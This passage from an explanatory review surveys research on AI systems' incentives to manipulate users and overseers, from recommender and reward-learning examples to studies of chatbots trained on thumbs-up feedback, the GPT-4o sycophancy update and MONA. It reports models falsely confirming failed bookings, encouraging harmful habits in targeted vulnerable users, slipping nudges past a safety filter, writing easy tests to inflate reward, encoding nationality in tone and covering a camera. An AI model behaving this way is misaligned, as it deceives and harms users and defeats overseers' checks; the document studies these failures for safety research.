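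An objective that leaves out an effect also leaves out any harm the effect does. For example, if the designer treats readers' trust as delicate and holds it at its default, the recommender loses no reward by destroying that trust with clickbait. An influence penalty could lower its reward for doing so. The choice between the two methods depends partly on whether the designer worries more about deliberate influence or about side effects.

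### The world nobody has seen

To score five panda posts using the original opinions, the training program has to predict how a user would respond to the second post if the first had not made them a fan. No such user exists in the example, because everyone who reaches the second post has clicked on the first and become a fan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, so a designer has to calculate them in a simulation or make further assumptions.

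Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click predictor on posts offered individually. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), proposes showing each user only one post. The commenter who invented the panda example points out that this would severely limit the training data and might make recommendations much worse.

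Carey's 2024 version rewards the clicks that users would have given if they had seen only *inert* posts, which leave their preferences unchanged. These clicks are also hypothetical, so he suggests inferring them with the user model that Carroll and colleagues developed for their penalty. The method therefore depends on that model's assumptions about how people choose.

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a learned predictor can get the hypothetical case wrong in a way that restores the manipulation. In their example, an algorithm chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good. If a strong opponent uses the mace to beat a new player, the player wrongly concludes that the mace is better and buys one. To remove the incentive for this, the designer rewards the algorithm for the purchase it predicts for a player who still has the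 original opinion of the weapons.

But the match also teaches the player how to use the weapon they have just faced. With invented prices of $5 for the sword and $20 for the mace, the possibilities are:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's opinion | Skill learned | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longsword | Equally good | Sword | $5 |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | $20 |
| Mace, with the opinion held fixed | Equally good | Mace | Never observed |

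The data fit two explanations. If players buy the mace because of their opinion, the missing entry is $5 and the algorithm gains nothing by choosing the mace opponent. If they buy it because of their new skill, the missing entry is $20. A predictor that has learned the second explanation will still lead the algorithm to manipulate players, even though the diagram has no path through their opinion. Some data on the missing case might exist, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that it could come from very unusual players, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of every player on that artist's behaviour.

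One of the incentive researchers replied under the post that an agent with no control incentive on a variable can still affect it as a side effect. The team had therefore added "instrumental" to the name, to make clear that the concept covers only influence used as a means to reward. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger was greater than this, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The researcher agreed that there might be subtleties there.

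Armstrong and Gorman seem right that the new name doesn't solve the problem. Side effects can occur even when the predictor is perfect, whereas the mace problem comes from a predictor that has learned the wrong cause. More matches of the same kind would not correct the predictor, because opinion and skill always change together in them. The designer would need players for whom only one had changed, perhaps through a tutorial on using a mace. Carey and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that removing an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for the one the designer wants to protect.

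### When the agent learns its reward from a person

When designers can't write down what they want, they can have an agent learn its reward function from human feedback. This creates another path through the person, because the agent may be able to influence the feedback so that it learns a reward that is easier to earn. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg require that an agent's actions cannot influence this learning process. Their proposal bases the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had not acted, and Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a case of the path-specific method.

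A kitchen example shows how this changes the incentive. An assistant can make ten onion soups or four tomato soups, and earns 1 point for each soup that matches the kind the person says they want. If the assistant asks a neutral question, 20% of people say onion and 80% say tomato. If it praises onion soup first, 80% say onion, including everyone who would have said onion without the praise.

If the reward depends on the answer the person actually gives, a plain question earns 5.2 points on average (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4) and a leading question earns 8.8, so the assistant gains by asking the leading question. If the reward instead depends on what the person *would have said* to the plain question, the plain question still earns 5.2 points, but the leading question earns at most 3.2. Only a quarter of the people who say onion after the leading question would have said it in response to the plain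 one, and the assistant can't tell which people these are, so it does best by making tomato soup for everyone.

This protection has a drawback if the person's unprompted answer is a poor guide to what they would like. Someone might say tomato only because they have never tasted onion soup, and the assistant would gain nothing by offering them a taste. The designer also faces the same problem as before, since nobody can observe what a person would have said unprompted once they have heard the praise.

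Farquhar and colleagues also count *decoupled approval*, a method by Uesato and colleagues, as a special case. The agent takes one action but receives feedback on a different one drawn from the same policy. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, that action does not directly receive the inflated reward.

### Manipulating another assistant's teacher

An assistant may also gain by influencing a person who is teaching somebody else's assistant. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a person and an AI assistant. The assistants make two types of vaccine, and a team's reward is

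$$R = \theta N_1 + (1-\theta)N_2$$

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type of vaccine, and θ is the person's preference, between 0 and 1, which the assistants don't know. Each person states which type they prefer, and then each assistant makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The person on the other team does best to give in and withhold honest feedback, which changes what their own assistant learns to make.

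Ward and colleagues propose a *shared value prior*, an assumption built into the assistants that different people want similar things. In the game, the two values of θ must differ by less than 1/18. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 points to either team, whatever its θ. Making 90 of the first type is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ exceeds 5/9. If the two people state opposite preferences, one θ is below 1/2 and the other is above it, so both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, and 50 of each type is the better choice for both teams. Each assistant can learn this only from an honest statement by the other team's person, so it has a reason to let that person speak freely.

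The information isn't worth much in this game. When the people disagree, a team's assistant gains less than 5 points by making 50 of each type instead of 90 of its own person's favourite. A manipulation that gained more could still be worthwhile. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an assistant that values another person's answers might interrogate them for as much information as possible. The assumption that people want similar things may also be false.

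Commenting on Ward's (2022) informal account of the same work, Rohin Shah objected that the benefit is temporary. Once the assistant has learned as much as it can about its own reward, it no longer needs the other person's answers and can start manipulating that person. Ward replied that keeping the assistant uncertain for longer might help, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time. But he shared Shah's wariness of false assumptions and said he was not sure he endorsed his own proposal.

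The same account proves that manipulation can make feedback useless. If a manipulator can get people to behave in any way it likes, and its choice does not depend on what they want, their behaviour contains no information about their preferences. An observer who can't rule out such manipulation faces a similar difficulty. This matters for any assistant that learns from human behaviour, including one that manipulates nobody.

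A path-specific objective could in principle remove the incentive for the threat by fixing the other person's statement at what they would have said without it. But this would protect somebody else's user and might leave the designer's own team worse off. Ward and colleagues argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the shared value prior, because if the assumption is correct, their assistants learn more about what their own users want.

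## Language models trained on user feedback

The assistants in the vaccine game used people's statements to learn what to make. Chatbot developers can use a signal that is easier to collect, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user clicks beside an answer. A click depends on both the answer and the person judging it, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups can get more of them by giving better answers or by changing how the person judges its answers.

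Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, and the booking fails with an error that the user can't see. If 20% of users give a thumbs-up to an honest report of the error and 90% to a false confirmation, training favours the lie. The user still wants the flight and now wrongly believes they have it. The chatbot could also talk the user out of the trip, so that the missing booking no longer matters to them. Or it could exploit the user's judgement without changing it, for example by praising a bad plan to someone who likes praise. Telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophancy*. In training, a thumbs-up earned in any of these ways counts as much as one for a correct booking.

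### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would learn such behaviour. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained language model, and had it talk to simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then used a training method called KTO to make the model more likely to give answers like those with thumbs-ups and less likely to give answers like those with thumbs-downs. They repeated this cycle with each updated model.

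| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drinking, theft or violence |
| Booking help | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky action | Taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and encourage the action |
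| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the models did not need a long-term plan. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, which did not make the behaviour significantly worse. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation over long horizons to become more effective as training methods improve.

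### Targeting a small minority

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users in the therapy task *gameable*, meaning that harmful influence could get them to give positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

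Even a group this small can change which policy scores highest. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 3 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, honest advice for everyone averages 7.92 and encouragement for everyone averages 3.12. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else honest advice averages 8.02, which is the highest possible score but only 0.1 points above honest advice for everyone.

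The model identified its targets from notes about each user, which described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. When the notes instead said that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, and the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others. A model that maximises reward would still harm some users who are not gameable, because with the ratings above, encouragement earns more reward on average whenever the chance that a user is gameable is more than one half.

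Williams and colleagues also had a model write its reasoning on a scratchpad that users couldn't see. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often accepted deceiving users for their own supposed benefit. This may not be evidence of intent, because earlier research had found that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and because the researchers had used what they call a very extreme prompt to make the model explain its motives.

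### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The first safeguard was to mix standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language, but those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model.

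The second safeguard was a filter that used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations from the training data if it classified the chatbot's behaviour as harmful. The researchers tried general instructions, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best across all the tasks.

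In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to nudge users away from booking, for example by questioning whether they should travel given the weather. The filter had access to the error, and its instructions classed hiding errors as deception, but it often missed the nudges. With the filter in place, training rewarded answers that both pleased the user and got past the filter. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the obvious harm, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

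These results show that the incentive can shape a model's behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens with real users. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful risks had good experiences afterwards, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In three of the four tasks, Llama 3 8B played both the chatbot and the user, so some of what the chatbot learned may work only on that model. *LOGIGEN* (2026) gives an example from training agents to carry out tasks. In one setting, an agent kept scoring well with the simulated user it had trained with, but its performance with a different one rose and then fell.

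Williams and colleagues cite related evidence from a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were outsiders rather than users, which normally makes them harder for a model to target, because it has no information about who will judge its answer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

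OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's training combines several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed the handling of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

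Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points less than an honest one on the main signal and 3 points more on user feedback. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery loses 1 point overall. If the weights are equal, flattery gains half a point, so training favours it even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up clicks, and a model that has learned to win clicks should do well whether or not it serves people better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It then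 began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

The episode is better evidence than a simulation that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a real product. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report what would have happened without the new signal, so the size of the signal's effect is unknown. OpenAI's account also doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned to identify vulnerable users.

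In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That change could penalise lies that users later discover. But a longer horizon also lets a model earn more reward by gradually changing what satisfies people.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a separate *preference model* to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its predictions as the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when human preference data bias this learned reward and lead to sycophantic behaviour, and proposes a way to reduce the effect.

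### What real users reward

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to look for *disempowerment potential* in a sample of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The term means a risk that the conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

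In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. But users gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, often including expressions of regret. Users who have come to believe something false may not know that anything went wrong, unlike those who regret an action.

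These results suggest that training directly on thumbs-up clicks could reward a model for misleading people. They don't prove that distortion caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The people who choose to rate conversations may also differ from other users.

A preference model may behave differently from raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. On these artificial prompts, the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged the behaviour.

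Unlike observing conversations, an experiment can establish how a sycophantic model affects people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 800 people to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The paper's main conclusion is that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on it. Because neither version was neutral, the comparison can't separate the effect of flattery from that of harsh criticism. It is still relevant to ordinary use, since leading commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version did.

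### Ability to persuade

A model may be able to change people's minds without having learned to do so for reward. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested this ability on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. The experimenters gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics, while in the other they didn't ask for such tactics and told it not to deceive people.

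In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one manipulative tactic when the instructions told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Another language model identified the tactics, which included appeals to fear or guilt and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings.

How often a model uses manipulative tactics is a poor guide to how many people it will influence. The version instructed to manipulate used these tactics more than three times as often as the other version, but this usually made no significant difference to the outcome. In the policy and finance studies, both versions generally changed beliefs more than the cards did. In the health study, the results were weaker, and the version not instructed to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change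 in the intended direction, though this does not show that the appeals reduced the change.

The study counted any change in belief in the intended direction, so the measured effects also include those of ordinary argument. Participants had little at stake because the funds and supplements were fictitious. The experiment shows what Gemini could do when the prompt gave it a hidden goal, but not whether its training had rewarded it for influencing people.

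In the same study, the model used more manipulative tactics in artificially generated conversations than with real participants, whether or not the experimenters had asked it to use them. This is another reason to be careful with simulated users.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of an outcome

One way to remove some incentives for influence is to stop rewarding an action for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their version myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

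$$r^{I}(s_t,a) + r^{A}(s_t,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model.

In the risky-action task above, a chatbot encourages a user to gamble, the user enjoys it, and the chatbot's next message gets a better rating. Ordinary training can credit the encouragement with that later rating. MONA would credit it only with its immediate reward and the overseer's forecast. An overseer who thought gambling was a bad idea would give the encouragement a low score, however happy the user was afterwards.

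Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three other tasks. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests the model had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

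In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept it. The researchers designed the task so that nationality perfectly predicted which decision would earn reward. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the stated nationality made little difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

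The third task was a simple grid game in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw this, but an agent could cover the camera with one block and earn reward for pushing in both. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, while agents with longer horizons learned to cover the camera. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the basic result and began testing forecasts from learned models.

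Agents trained with MONA generally earn less measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way. They can also miss useful behaviour, because an agent gets no credit for a good plan if the overseer can't see why its first step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that looked like a mistake to experts. In early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended studying it for much more capable ones.

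### Influence on the overseer

MONA removes the incentive to set up higher rewards at later steps, but the agent can still gain by influencing the overseer's current forecast. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater think an action will turn out well. They say MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single answer. If the user is the overseer, a false booking confirmation still gets an immediate thumbs-up.

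The forecast must also not depend on the action's actual effects. In another version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the forecast with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The model being trained learned to influence this copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected decisions.

Rewards based on forecasts can also encourage the wrong behaviour. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on the engagement that a fixed model predicts for each user. If such a model correctly predicts that angry videos will keep someone watching, the recommender is rewarded for showing them. To protect users with a forecast, the overseer has to predict whether the action is good for them, not just how they will react.

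*Hindsight simulation*, a method by Liang and colleagues, is nearly the opposite remedy for sycophancy. It gives overseers a simulation of an answer's consequences before they rate the answer. In the booking example, an overseer who saw the user arrive at the airport without a ticket would probably give the false confirmation a thumbs-down. Farquhar and colleagues object that rewarding outcomes brings back the incentive for multi-step plans that overseers don't understand. They prefer to keep the forecasts and use other methods to help overseers judge each answer.
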